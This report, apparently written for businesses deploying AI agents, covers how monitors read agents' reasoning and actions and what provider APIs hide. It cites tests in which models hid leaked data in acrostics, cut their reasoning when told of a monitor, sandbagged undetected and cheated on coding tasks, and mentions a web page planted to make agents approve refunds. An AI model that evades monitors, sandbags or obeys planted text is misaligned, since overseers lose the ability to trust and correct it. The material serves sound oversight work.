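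Defenders of reasoning monitors reply that reasoning is harder to leave out when the task requires it. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or word fragment, it writes, so to solve a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor can then read them too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which reviews the debate, cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025) for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. But it also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

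OpenAI tested the reply on GPT-6 Astra. The model had to work on a software task while secretly solving a maths problem and hiding the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, so it could not solve them without reasoning. Astra solved them, but a full-context monitor looking for irrelevant maths detected the maths every time. OpenAI found no sign that the model could disguise the necessary reasoning as ordinary text.

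This is good evidence for hard tasks, but much of what a deployer worries about is easy to do. Paying 480 euros too early takes one tool call and almost no thought. The monitor can usually rely on the action record for this, since it includes the payment and lacks the confirmation. Neither the reasoning nor the action record works well for misbehaviour that is both easy and inconspicuous, such as deliberately doing a slightly worse job.

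### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Its reasoning-only scores were lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths of reasoning, and its full-context scores were generally lower too. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes empty. The gap largely closed on several tests when OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length. It remained on a test of whether patients' opinions influence health answers. The opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified those answers as if it had reached them independently.

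Astra's action-only scores were higher than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not always because it behaved better. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures in a document. Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions, while Astra put them in encoded comments that the monitor could easily spot. OpenAI concludes that Astra was no less inclined to hide the leak but was worse at hiding it.

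Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tested this with instructions such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still gave the correct name.

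AISI measured how well Astra solves competition maths problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, meaning that it solves half of the problems that take a person that long. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the figure is roughly right, the argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in writing applies to fewer tasks than it did a model generation ago.

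OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use these abilities against a monitor. It instructed the model to attack a decoy server and varied what it said about monitoring. When OpenAI didn't mention a monitor, a reasoning-only monitor caught every attack. When it only told Astra that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks consisted of tool calls with no reasoning. The full-context monitor still caught all of them, and in the runs without reasoning it must have relied on the actions. This is a reason for deployers not to mention the monitor in the agent's instructions.

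The results were worse for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI told Astra to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong and to avoid detection. A reasoning-only monitor built to detect sandbagging caught less than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately failed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which read the full run, caught almost none for either model. A deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a real mistake, so the actions couldn't reveal sandbagging that the reasoning left out.

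Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave or evade the monitor, so they show Astra's capabilities but not how it behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI's other tests found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. Still, the trend extends beyond OpenAI. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it also describes the reasoning as legible and informative. After adjusting for length, Google DeepMind found no increase in Argon's control over its reasoning. All three companies now publish some comparison of monitors with and without access to the reasoning, but they use different tasks and metrics, so nobody can rank the models from these reports.

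### Why training against the monitor spoils the signal

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This can teach a model to cheat. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes a frontier model that was supposed to fix a small code repository but found a way to score well without fixing it. OpenAI could read this in the model's chain of thought.

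Davies and Bearman warn that penalising the content of reasoning during training pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of giving up the behaviour. Suppose a coding task earns 1 point if the tests pass, an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and cheating always works. Cheating then earns 1 point on average and honest work earns 0.3. If the developer deducts 1 point whenever the monitor finds cheating in the reasoning, a model that plans its cheating openly earns 0, which is less than honest work. But a model that cheats without mentioning it still earns 1. If training ever produces such a run, it will reinforce it. The monitor then raises fewer and fewer alarms while the cheating continues, and the developer may take this as a sign that the penalty worked.

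A deployer that only reads the reasoning and acts on alarms does not create this pressure, because it isn't changing the model. It would create the pressure if it fine-tuned the model on runs selected because their reasoning passed the monitor.

Reasoning can become less informative even when nobody penalises it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It compares the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with a version that is better at controlling its reasoning. The more controllable version was harder to monitor on hidden side tasks even when nobody told it to conceal anything, and the gap remained when the two models' reasoning was equally long. The transcripts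 suggest that it completed the side tasks without mentioning them.

Training can also make a model easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep information about its output in its reasoning, without rewarding or punishing any particular behaviour. On three benchmarks, the method made the model's safety-related behaviour easier to predict from its reasoning. Only a company that trains models can apply such a method, so a deployer has to accept the monitorability of the model it uses. It should also check that monitorability again after every model upgrade, since a monitor that worked with GPT-5.6 Sol may catch less with Astra.

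### Probes on the model's activations

If the text leaves out what drives an action, the activations may still contain it. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and estimates whether some property is present, for instance whether a request is an attempt at hacking. In the simplest version, the developer collects examples with and without the property, records the activations h at a chosen point in the model, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that this score separates the two groups:

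score = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a score between 0 and 1. For example, with two activations of 0.8 and −0.3, weights of 2 and 1, and a constant of −0.5, the total is 0.8 and the score is about 0.69. Real models have thousands of activations at each point, but the calculation is the same and takes very little time.

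In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind describes using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main attraction of probes is their low cost. Having a second language model read every interaction can double the cost of a service if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe uses activations that the first model has already computed, so it adds only a small calculation of its own.

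The main weakness the researchers found is that probes are fragile when the data changes. In particular, probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. This matters a great deal for agents because their context grows with every tool result.

These probes also examine what a user asks for, which is different from detecting what an agent intends. The researchers list probes on the model's own output as future work. For the refund agent, their results would support a probe that recognises a malicious customer message, but they provide little evidence for one that recognises a premature payment or a change of goal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests activation monitoring for cases where neither the reasoning nor the answer mentions the influence, and OpenAI is looking into it as an alternative to reading Astra's reasoning. Activation monitoring is promising for this purpose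 but not yet established.

### Rules that need raw reasoning

A monitor doesn't need the raw reasoning to check a rule that the deployer can state in terms of actions and data, which covers most of the table. If the refund agent requests a payment before the courier's confirmation arrives, it has broken the rule whatever it was thinking. Seeing the reasoning might give the shop a few seconds' warning, but a check in the harness can block the payment without it.

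Seeing the reasoning helps when the action record is complete but ambiguous, as with an extra order lookup or an email sent after the agent reads confidential material. METR's 28-point gain for GPT-5 comes from this kind of ambiguity. It is the best available estimate of what a deployer might gain, though newer models may well yield less. In these cases, a deployer can manage without the reasoning if it accepts a stricter rule that also stops some legitimate work.

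A monitor needs raw reasoning to enforce rules about why the agent acts, including any rule against deliberate underperformance and the requirement to review permissions when the agent's goal changes. Actions can sometimes refute a stated purpose but can't confirm one. Even with raw reasoning, these rules remain unreliable, as the sandbagging results show. A deployer that can't obtain raw reasoning should replace these rules with checks on declared tasks where it can, and record the rules it can't replace as blind spots.

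Whatever the rule, the deployer should use the agent's reasoning to raise an alarm, never to cancel one. The shop has good grounds to stop the refund agent if it writes that it will pay without confirmation. But if the agent writes that the courier has confirmed the return, the shop should still check its own records for the courier's reply.

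## What model APIs return of the reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google never return the raw reasoning of their current models. Their APIs can return a summary of it, an encrypted copy that only the provider can read, and a count of the reasoning tokens. The companies differ in which of these they return by default. They also change their terms often, so any description of them needs a date.

### Anthropic

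Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, as it stood on 25 November 2026, describes a response as a series of blocks. When a Claude model reasons before it answers, one or more thinking blocks come before the answer. Each has a text field, `thinking`, and a `signature` field that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. If the `display` setting is `summarized`, the `thinking` field contains a summary of the reasoning, and if it is `omitted`, the field is empty. In Anthropic's words, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought."

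Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return summaries of their reasoning unless the deployer turns them off, while Opus 4.7 and all later models omit them unless the deployer turns them on. A deployer that upgrades from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 without changing its request will therefore stop receiving summaries, without getting an error. It will still receive thinking blocks, so a log that only counts blocks will look complete.

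The main benefit Anthropic claims for omitting summaries is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. Omitting them doesn't save money, because Anthropic bills for the full reasoning either way. A deployer that wants summaries for its monitor can switch them on, and the only downside is a short delay.

The model the deployer calls produces the reasoning, and a different model summarises it. The reasoning model never receives the summary. Anthropic says summarisation preserves the key ideas, but it does not promise to keep every sentence a monitor might need.

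Even with summaries switched on, some calls return no readable reasoning. The model may skip reasoning on an easy request, so the response has no thinking block. Anthropic may also redact part of the reasoning for safety, and the response then contains a `redacted_thinking` block with only encrypted data. The deployer should record whether a thinking block is missing, empty or redacted, because only a missing block suggests that the model didn't reason.

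Some newer Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls. Anthropic describes these as notes to the person watching the agent about what the model just found and what it will do next. They also arrive in thinking blocks, and under the `summarized` setting a program can't tell them apart from summaries of reasoning. A monitor could therefore mistake a note written for an audience, such as "the courier has confirmed the return", for a summary of the model's reasoning, which may have been different. A newer setting, `updates`, returns the notes as readable text but hides the reasoning, so the deployer can get either both kinds of text mixed together or the notes alone.

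A deployer might try to get around these limits by telling the model to write its reasoning into the answer. Anthropic warns that on six recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the API may refuse such a request and label the refusal `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to change the prompt rather than retry on another model. If the shop told its refund agent to write out all its thoughts before each payment for the log, the API might refuse the request, leaving the refund unpaid.

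### OpenAI

OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, as it stood on 22 November 2026, recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work. The Responses API, the company's main interface for agents, returns a list of items such as messages and tool requests, with the model's reasoning in a separate item. By default this item contains no readable text. To get a summary, the deployer has to set the `summary` parameter to `concise`, `detailed` or `auto`, where `auto` selects the most detailed summariser available for the model. For its latest models, OpenAI may also require the deployer's organisation to complete verification before it can use the summarisers.

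In OpenAI's example, a developer asks for the capital of France and gets back a summary that begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question". The first person makes it easy to mistake the summary for the model's own chain of thought. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that in its hosted products "a summarizer model reviews and blocks harmful content from being shown". This filtering makes sense for chat users, but it may remove passages that should have alerted a monitor. A deployer can't measure how often this happens because it never sees the original reasoning. It should at least label the text in its records as a summary, so that an investigator doesn't later quote it as the agent's own reasoning.

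If OpenAI stores the response, the full reasoning stays on its servers and the deployer can refer back to it on later calls. If the deployer has turned storage off, or has an agreement under which OpenAI retains none of its data, OpenAI returns the reasoning in the reasoning item's `encrypted_content` field. In June 2026 a deployer still had to request this field, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*. By November OpenAI was returning it automatically.

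### Google

The 24 June 2026 version of Google's *Gemini thinking* covers the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon three months later, so the details may differ for that model. In Google's newer Interactions API, reasoning appears as "thought" steps listed in order among the tool calls and outputs. Each step has a `signature`, which is an encrypted representation of the reasoning, and may have a `summary`.

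The signature is always present, but a deployer has to request the summary by setting `thinking_summaries` to `auto`. The summary may still be empty if the model reasoned only briefly or if the thought was an image. Google says its models generate full thoughts and then output summaries, and it doesn't mention a separate model that writes them. It recommends using the summaries to work out why a model failed and to improve prompts, which is closer to debugging than to monitoring.

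Google's older interface, `generateContent`, has no separate thought steps. Google explained in May 2026 that this interface attaches the signature to other parts of the response, such as a tool request. Software therefore has to look for reasoning in a different place in each interface.

### What the token counts show

The deployer does get an exact measure of how much reasoning it isn't reading. OpenAI gives an example of a response with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. The model thus spent 86% of its output on text the deployer couldn't read, and at most 162 tokens were left for the answer. In OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the period of its o3 and o4-mini models, o4-mini is asked for a joke and spends 128 of its 148 output tokens on reasoning. (The joke is about atoms, which make up everything.)

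In an example from Google, the model generated 297 thought tokens and 171 output tokens, so reasoning made up 63% of the total. Such examples don't measure typical use. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in its output total. Anthropic does too, and has a separate field for the reasoning part. Google reports reasoning and output separately, so a program that subtracts reasoning from output to find the length of the visible answer gets 162 tokens in OpenAI's example but minus 126 in Google's. All three companies charge the deployer for the full reasoning, whatever the length of the summary.

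A monitor can use the reasoning token count to find missing summaries. If the model used 2,000 reasoning tokens and the API returned no summary, either the deployer didn't request one or the provider failed to supply it. If the count is zero, there was nothing to summarise. Without the count, these cases may look the same in the log.

The count could also serve as a weak alarm. Suppose the refund agent usually uses about 300 reasoning tokens before a payment and one day uses 9,000. Someone might want to review that refund, but the customer may just have written a confusing complaint. A low count doesn't show that an action is safe either, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked a decoy server in OpenAI's tests without any reasoning.

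### How an encrypted reasoning block travels

An encrypted reasoning block contains reasoning that only the provider can read, and the deployer sends it back on later calls. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Green (2026) explains why providers hand over text they don't want anyone else to read. A model has to pause its reasoning whenever it requests a tool, and it needs that reasoning again when the result comes in. The provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers, but many API conversations don't run as persistent sessions. The deployer's software carries the transcript from call to call, and under some agreements the provider isn't supposed to retain anything. Encryption lets the deployer store the reasoning for the provider without being able to read it.

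Green examined the reasoning blocks that OpenAI and Anthropic return. Each consists mainly of a long, random-looking string that grows when the model reasons more, and the API returns an error if anyone has altered it. Authenticated encryption, which hides text and reveals tampering, behaves this way. Anthropic calls its version a signature, but Green found no digital signature in it.

In the refund case, suppose the model concludes in its first call that the customer sounds honest and that it should pay her quickly. The block then makes a round trip:

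1. The provider encrypts this reasoning and returns it together with a request to look up the order.
2. The shop's harness stores the block, runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation.
3. The harness sends everything back, including the block, as input for the second call.
4. The provider decrypts the block and puts the reasoning back into the model's input, and the model continues from there.

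The conclusion that the customer is honest may now influence every later step, including the payment. The shop has a complete copy of that conclusion in its log but can't read it.

OpenAI says that for customers with zero data retention it decrypts the block in memory, never writes it to disk, and discards it after generating the response. A deployer usually can't avoid the problem by discarding the blocks. Anthropic requires the deployer to send them back unmodified while the model is using tools. Google's *Thought signatures*, a June 2026 guide for its cloud customers, compares the signature to a "save state" and says that Gemini 3 models reject a request if a required signature is missing. Leaving the reasoning out can also make the agent perform worse. OpenAI found that including it improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a coding test.

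Editing the summary does not affect the agent. When a block's text is omitted, for example, Anthropic's server ignores anything the deployer puts in the empty field and reconstructs the reasoning from the encrypted copy. So a deployer that disagrees with what the agent seems to be thinking has to intervene by sending a new message or blocking a tool call.

Unread reasoning now influences the model for longer than it used to. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 ignored reasoning from earlier turns, where a turn is everything the model does in response to one user message. Since GPT-5.6, available reasoning from earlier turns is put back into the model's input by default. Anthropic's Opus models have kept reasoning from earlier turns since Opus 4.5. The refund agent's conclusions from the customer's first message may therefore still be in its input when she sends her fifth.

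The reasoning can also disappear partway through a run. OpenAI removes it when the deployer moves the conversation to a different family of models, to a less capable model in the same family, or to another organisation's account. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI also removes it if anyone has changed the earlier part of the conversation. The `input_transformations` field helps the deployer find out why the reasoning was removed. When a deployer switches models, Anthropic drops any reasoning the new model can't read, for instance in a switch from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5. On four of its newest models, Anthropic also drops reasoning from any account that isn't linked to the current one, and it says the request then continues without an error.

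After such a loss, the agent continues from the visible conversation without the reasoning behind it, as it might after compaction. Its behaviour may change without any explanation in the log. A deployer should record OpenAI's field and every change of model, so an investigator can at least see when the agent lost its earlier reasoning.

Green reported security weaknesses in the handling of these blocks to both companies in 2026. OpenAI said his report was not reproducible, while Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might change its advice to developers.

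Anthropic warns that thinking blocks can also contain private information that someone inspecting a transcript can't see. If the refund agent has reasoned about a customer's illness, the shop may be storing that reasoning in its logs without knowing it. If she asks the shop to delete her data, it can't search the blocks for her name, so it should treat every block as if it contained everything the agent has read.

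### Models that return the full text

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from AWS, which sells access to Claude. The Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary and encrypted the rest. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic stopped sending the summary by default. A deployer that built a monitor around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning would have had to rebuild it for Claude 4 to work from summaries.

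Open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, still provide the full reasoning text. OpenAI says the raw chain of thought of the gpt-oss models is meant for analysis and safety research by the people who implement the models. For anyone serving gpt-oss through the Responses API, OpenAI added a `content` field to the reasoning item to hold the raw text alongside the summary. It doesn't fill this field for its own hosted models.

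A deployer using gpt-oss should record the reasoning as soon as the model produces it. OpenAI tells developers to drop earlier reasoning from the conversation when the next exchange begins after a final answer, so a monitor that reads only the current input will miss it. The deployer can also read the model's activations, which no summary contains. But the deployer must run the model itself or find a host that returns the raw reasoning, and is limited to what an open-weight model can do.

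### Why the providers withhold it

One reason is concern about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Full reasoning would be particularly useful for this because it shows how the better model reached its answers. OpenAI describes its removal of reasoning items when a conversation changes hands as "one of our safeguards against distillation". Anthropic says it ties thinking blocks to an account because distillers could otherwise more easily move the transcripts they had collected to new accounts after Anthropic banned the old one.

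The companies also cite misuse and safety. Anthropic says, without elaborating, that summaries offer the full benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". OpenAI wrote that it showed reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". In its guide to gpt-oss, OpenAI explains that raw reasoning may contain harmful content or reveal information the developer wanted to keep from users, such as the model's instructions. It therefore tells developers who run gpt-oss not to show the raw text to end users.

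Monitoring gives providers another reason to withhold the raw reasoning. If customers could read it, the provider would want it to be polite, coherent and free of embarrassing remarks. The obvious way to achieve this is to train the model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable, but Davies and Bearman warn that such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. By showing customers a summary instead, the provider can avoid this training and keep the raw reasoning useful for its own monitors.

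These reasons don't all apply equally well to a deployer's monitor. The worry about harmful content concerns what end users see, and a monitor doesn't have to show them anything. OpenAI makes this distinction for gpt-oss, letting developers analyse the raw reasoning but asking them not to display it. The argument about training pressure is weaker against a deployer, which doesn't train the model, though deployers' complaints about ugly reasoning could eventually create the same pressure.

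Distillation is a harder objection to answer, because a deployer whose monitor receives the raw text could also copy or resell it. A provider can't easily distinguish a company that reads reasoning to catch bad refunds from one that collects it to train a competing model. The strongest case for withholding reasoning from monitors is therefore commercial, and it would be much weaker if a monitor could read the text without the deployer being able to copy it.

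### What deployers complain about

Deployers have a more basic complaint: they don't always get the summaries they request. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, users reported requesting summaries from o3 and o3-pro and receiving none. A reply on OpenAI's behalf called this "known and expected under certain request conditions", particularly when the request included tools, and said that leaving out the tools tended to produce summaries more reliably. This workaround doesn't help people building agents, which need tools to act. The reply added that OpenAI had improved the summaries for its GPT-5 models and planned to do the same for the older ones.

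Other complaints concern summaries that stopped without warning. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that the "concise" summary setting had begun to return nothing, and the reply acknowledged an apparent inconsistency in OpenAI's documentation. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer using Gemini 3 Pro Preview stopped receiving summaries for requests that had returned them before, but still received them when using the streaming version of the same call.

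These reports come from individual users, so they can't show how often summaries fail. The gaps the UK AI Security Institute encountered when it tested GPT-6 Astra are better evidence that the problem can be large.

The shop would get no readable text from the refund agent's four reasoning events (numbers 1, 3, 9 and 13) under any of the three companies' current defaults. With summaries switched on, it would get up to four short texts.

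### The APIs compared

| | Anthropic (25 November 2026) | OpenAI (22 November 2026) | Google (24 June 2026) | gpt-oss on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning by default | None on Opus 4.7 and later; a summary on earlier models | None | None | Full text |
| Available on request | Summary; on some models, progress updates | Summary, after verification for the latest models | Summary | Summary, if the deployer generates one |
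| Who writes the summary | A different model from the one in use | A summariser model that also blocks harmful content | No separate summariser mentioned | Whatever model the deployer chooses |
| What is encrypted | Full reasoning, in `signature` | Reasoning, in `encrypted_content`, when OpenAI doesn't store the response | A representation of the reasoning, in `signature` | Nothing |
| Reasoning tokens | Part of the output total, with a separate field | Part of the output total, with a separate field | Reported apart from the output total | The deployer can count them in the text |
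| Raw reasoning | Not available | Not available | Not available | Available |

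## Other agent steps that run on someone else's servers

Four of the seven refund events that happen outside the shop are reasoning. The other three are the web search, context compaction and the parcel lookup by the courier's agent. The shop could see even fewer steps if it let the provider run the whole agent loop. It also may not know for certain which model is making the decisions.

Before negotiating for a missing record, a deployer should check whether the API already offers it. Some records are missing only because the deployer didn't request them, or didn't log them when the API returned them by default, and a small change to the harness fixes that. Others are hidden by design, and no setting will produce them.

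### Searches and code that the provider runs

Suppose the refund agent uses OpenAI's built-in search tool to look for a recall notice. The shop learns about the search only afterwards, from `web_search_call` items in the response. According to OpenAI's search guide as of 26 November 2026, each item records an action, which can be searching the web, opening a page or finding text within a page. A search action "usually (but not always)" includes the queries.

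This exception matters because a query sends information out. The shop might forbid personal data in web searches. If the agent searches for the customer's name and address along with the coffee machine's model number, and the response omits that query, the monitor raises no alarm.

The pages the agent read are easier to recover. By default, the answer cites only the most relevant ones. The deployer can request the complete list of addresses through the `sources` field, which OpenAI notes is often longer than the list of citations. A forum page with planted text telling AI agents to approve every refund could influence the model without being cited. If the shop logs only the answer, a rule that flags payments made after the agent reads an unapproved site would miss that page. The full list doesn't record what each page contained when the agent read it. OpenAI also offers a `results` field,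 but its guide describes it for image searches, so a deployer would need to test what it returns for text.

A monitor can also miss the results of code the agent runs. OpenAI's code interpreter runs code the model has written, and OpenAI lists its outputs among the fields a deployer must request. Suppose the agent uses it to deduct 15% from 480 euros because a part is missing, gets 408, and then pays 480 anyway. Without the output, a rule that the payment must match the calculation can't catch the error.

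The shop can't interrupt a search on OpenAI's servers, but it can restrict the search beforehand. It can give OpenAI a list of up to 100 allowed domains, and it can limit the tool to cached or indexed pages. For recall notices, it would probably be enough to allow the manufacturer's site and the official product safety registers.

### What replaces a long context

A deployer can read the result of a compaction from Anthropic, but not from OpenAI or xAI.

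OpenAI's guide of 18 November 2026 describes automatic compaction, in which the deployer sets a threshold, for example 200,000 tokens. When the context crosses it, the server compacts the conversation mid-response, adds a compaction item to the output and lets the model continue. The item carries forward earlier state and reasoning in encrypted form, and OpenAI calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Some older material may stay readable beside it. In an example from OpenAI's reference pages, the user's request for a web page for a dog petting cafe remains in plain text. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* shows the same kind of encrypted item for Grok 4.7.

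Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, as of 26 November 2026, describes a summary that Claude writes on Anthropic's server. The API returns a block that contains the summary itself, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. The deployer can replace the default instructions for writing it, so the shop could, for instance, require every summary to quote what the courier said about the parcel.

That would be useful in the refund case, because the compaction falls between the courier's reply and the payment. Suppose the courier replied that the customer had printed a label but nobody had scanned the parcel, and the compacted version says that the courier has confirmed the return. The model will then pay because of that error. A check in the harness can still block the payment, since the shop has the original reply. But to check a rule that compaction must not alter any fact a payment depends on, the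 monitor needs both versions. It can compare the original with Anthropic's summary, but OpenAI's compacted item is encrypted, so the monitor can detect only that a compaction took place. The best it can do then is make the agent ask the courier again before paying.

OpenAI's automatic compaction can also hide which tools the agent has. If the deployer added a tool partway through the conversation, the tool's declaration goes into the encrypted item, and the model can still call the tool later. A monitor that reads the permitted tools from each new request would treat that call as unauthorised. The deployer should keep its own list of every tool it has added.

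Even a complete log of requests may not match what the model read. After compaction at a token threshold, Anthropic's API ignores everything before the summary, even if the harness still sends it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another feature, which clears old tool results or thinking blocks on the server before the prompt reaches Claude. An investigator could find the courier's reply in the shop's request and wrongly conclude that it was in the model's context when the model paid. The log should therefore include the context-editing settings and the position of each compaction.

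OpenAI poses the opposite danger because it suggests dropping items older than the latest compaction to keep requests small. A company that follows this suggestion and saves only its latest request would delete its last readable copy of the early conversation.

A deployer can avoid all this by having a model of its choice write the summary in its own software. UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the institute's testing software Inspect, describes this option alongside the providers' own compaction. Inspect's automatic mode tries the provider's version first, so a deployer that needs readable text has to choose the summary explicitly. Some reasoning may still be lost. Anthropic says that on models which preserve thinking from earlier turns, if the deployer rewrites part of the history, the thinking in any later turns it keeps will fail a check.

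### Agent loops hosted by the provider

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to run the agent loop. The deployer defines the agent and sends it a task, and the provider's servers call the model, run the built-in tools and manage the context. The deployer follows the run through a stream of events instead of recording the steps in its own harness.

These streams contain a lot of information about agents' actions. Anthropic's *Events*, the reference for its Claude Managed Agents service as of 13 October 2026, lists tool calls with their inputs, tool results, messages between agents and the creation of subagents. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* adds that the company's web console shows the changes a session made to its memory stores. According to OpenAI's *Agents* (10 September 2026), a command item in the company's Agents API contains the command, its folder, its exit code and, if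 available, its output.

OpenAI's items can include reasoning summaries. Anthropic's `agent.thinking` event, which Anthropic describes as "a progress signal, not a content carrier", holds only an identifier and a time, as does its compaction event. A deployer that moves from its own harness to Anthropic's hosted loop may therefore lose both the reasoning summaries and the readable compaction summaries that the ordinary API can provide. If the shop loses these summaries, any rule it has to raise an alarm when a summary mentions paying without confirmation will stop firing, and the event stream will show no sign of a fault.

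A deployer can still require its permission for actions in a hosted loop. Anthropic's *Session event stream* explains that a session pauses when a tool call needs confirmation under the deployer's policy, or when the agent calls a custom tool that the deployer runs itself. If the shop makes payment a custom tool, no payment happens until the shop's own software makes it. Watching the stream and interrupting a bad run is riskier, because an interruption can take longer to apply while tool calls are running.

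Under another policy, Anthropic's server decides whether to allow, hold or deny each call. The event records the decision, with a short code such as `high_risk` for a denial. The deployer can audit these decisions, but the code is too brief to explain them.

A monitor can also miss events by connecting late. Anthropic's stream delivers only what happens after it opens, but the deployer can retrieve the full event history until deleting the session. OpenAI warns that its saved items recover completed work but not every intermediate event, and that a completed turn doesn't guarantee that every tool succeeded. If the shop's rule is to close a case only after the refund has gone through, the monitor must therefore check the result of the payment call.

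Delegation inside a hosted loop may also be hidden. OpenAI's reference says that the content agents exchange can be plain text or encrypted. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* sets no fixed limit on how many subagents a run creates or how deep delegation goes. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* explains how to identify the commands that subagents ran, so their actions are easier to follow than their instructions.

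Codex shows that running the harness locally doesn't solve this problem. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* that since early June 2026, the session history has shown an unreadable string in place of the task a main agent gave to a subagent. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (2026) traces this to a change that OpenAI merged on 5 June. Codex now stores only the encrypted message and leaves the plain-text field empty, and OpenAI's servers decrypt the message for the receiving model. A monitor can't enforce a rule that subagents must stay within their assigned task, because it can see what the subagent did but not what the main agent told it to do.

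### Agents that belong to other companies

The shop reaches the courier's agent through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents built by different companies. A2A is designed to let agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. Version 1.0.0 of the specification lists this principle as "Opaque Execution", and a May 2025 copy of an earlier Google specification page includes the same principle.

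One reason is commercial, since the courier may not want every shop, or a rival courier with an account, to learn how its agent decides where to send a van. Another is security and privacy, since the agent may hold data about thousands of other customers. The A2A project cites security and protecting intellectual property, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds data privacy. These are good reasons, and the shop would probably object if the courier asked to read its refund agent's memory.

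According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the shop instead gets an agent card that identifies the remote agent and describes what it can do and how to reach it. The task has an identifier, a current state and a history. The two agents exchange messages, and the shop receives anything the task produces as an artifact, such as a document. The shop can log all of this, but it doesn't receive the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

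In the refund case, the task may change to completed with the message "Parcel received". The shop can't tell whether the courier's agent looked this up in the tracking system or its model guessed from the date on the label. The shop also can't enforce a rule that customer addresses go only to approved companies, because the courier's agent could pass the address to another agent.

The A2A protocol lets agents keep their internal steps secret but doesn't forbid them from disclosing those steps. Its messages can carry structured data, so the courier could return the time and place of the parcel's last scan. That would be better evidence than a sentence from a language model, though the shop would still have to trust that the courier took the data from the tracking system.

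### Which model answered

A monitor's checks may also depend on which model made a decision. Suppose the shop has tested its refund agent on one model and allows only that model to pay out more than 200 euros. The harness can record the model name it requested, but the provider's records may also contain only that requested name, not the name of the model that ran. OpenAI's reference for the Agents API describes an agent's `model` field as the requested model name.

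A model other than the one requested can answer for ordinary reasons. The model name may be an alias that the provider later points to a newer version. A routing service may choose among several hosts, and software may fall back to a second model when the first is overloaded or refuses a request. The deployer can and should log these changes when they happen in its own software, but it depends on the provider to report those that happen on the provider's side.

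The provider may also have a reason not to report it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines covert substitution, in which a provider bills for one model but serves another, usually a cheaper one. The substitute may be a quantized copy of the advertised model, with its weights stored less precisely to save memory. Or the provider may use the substitute for only some requests, chosen at random.

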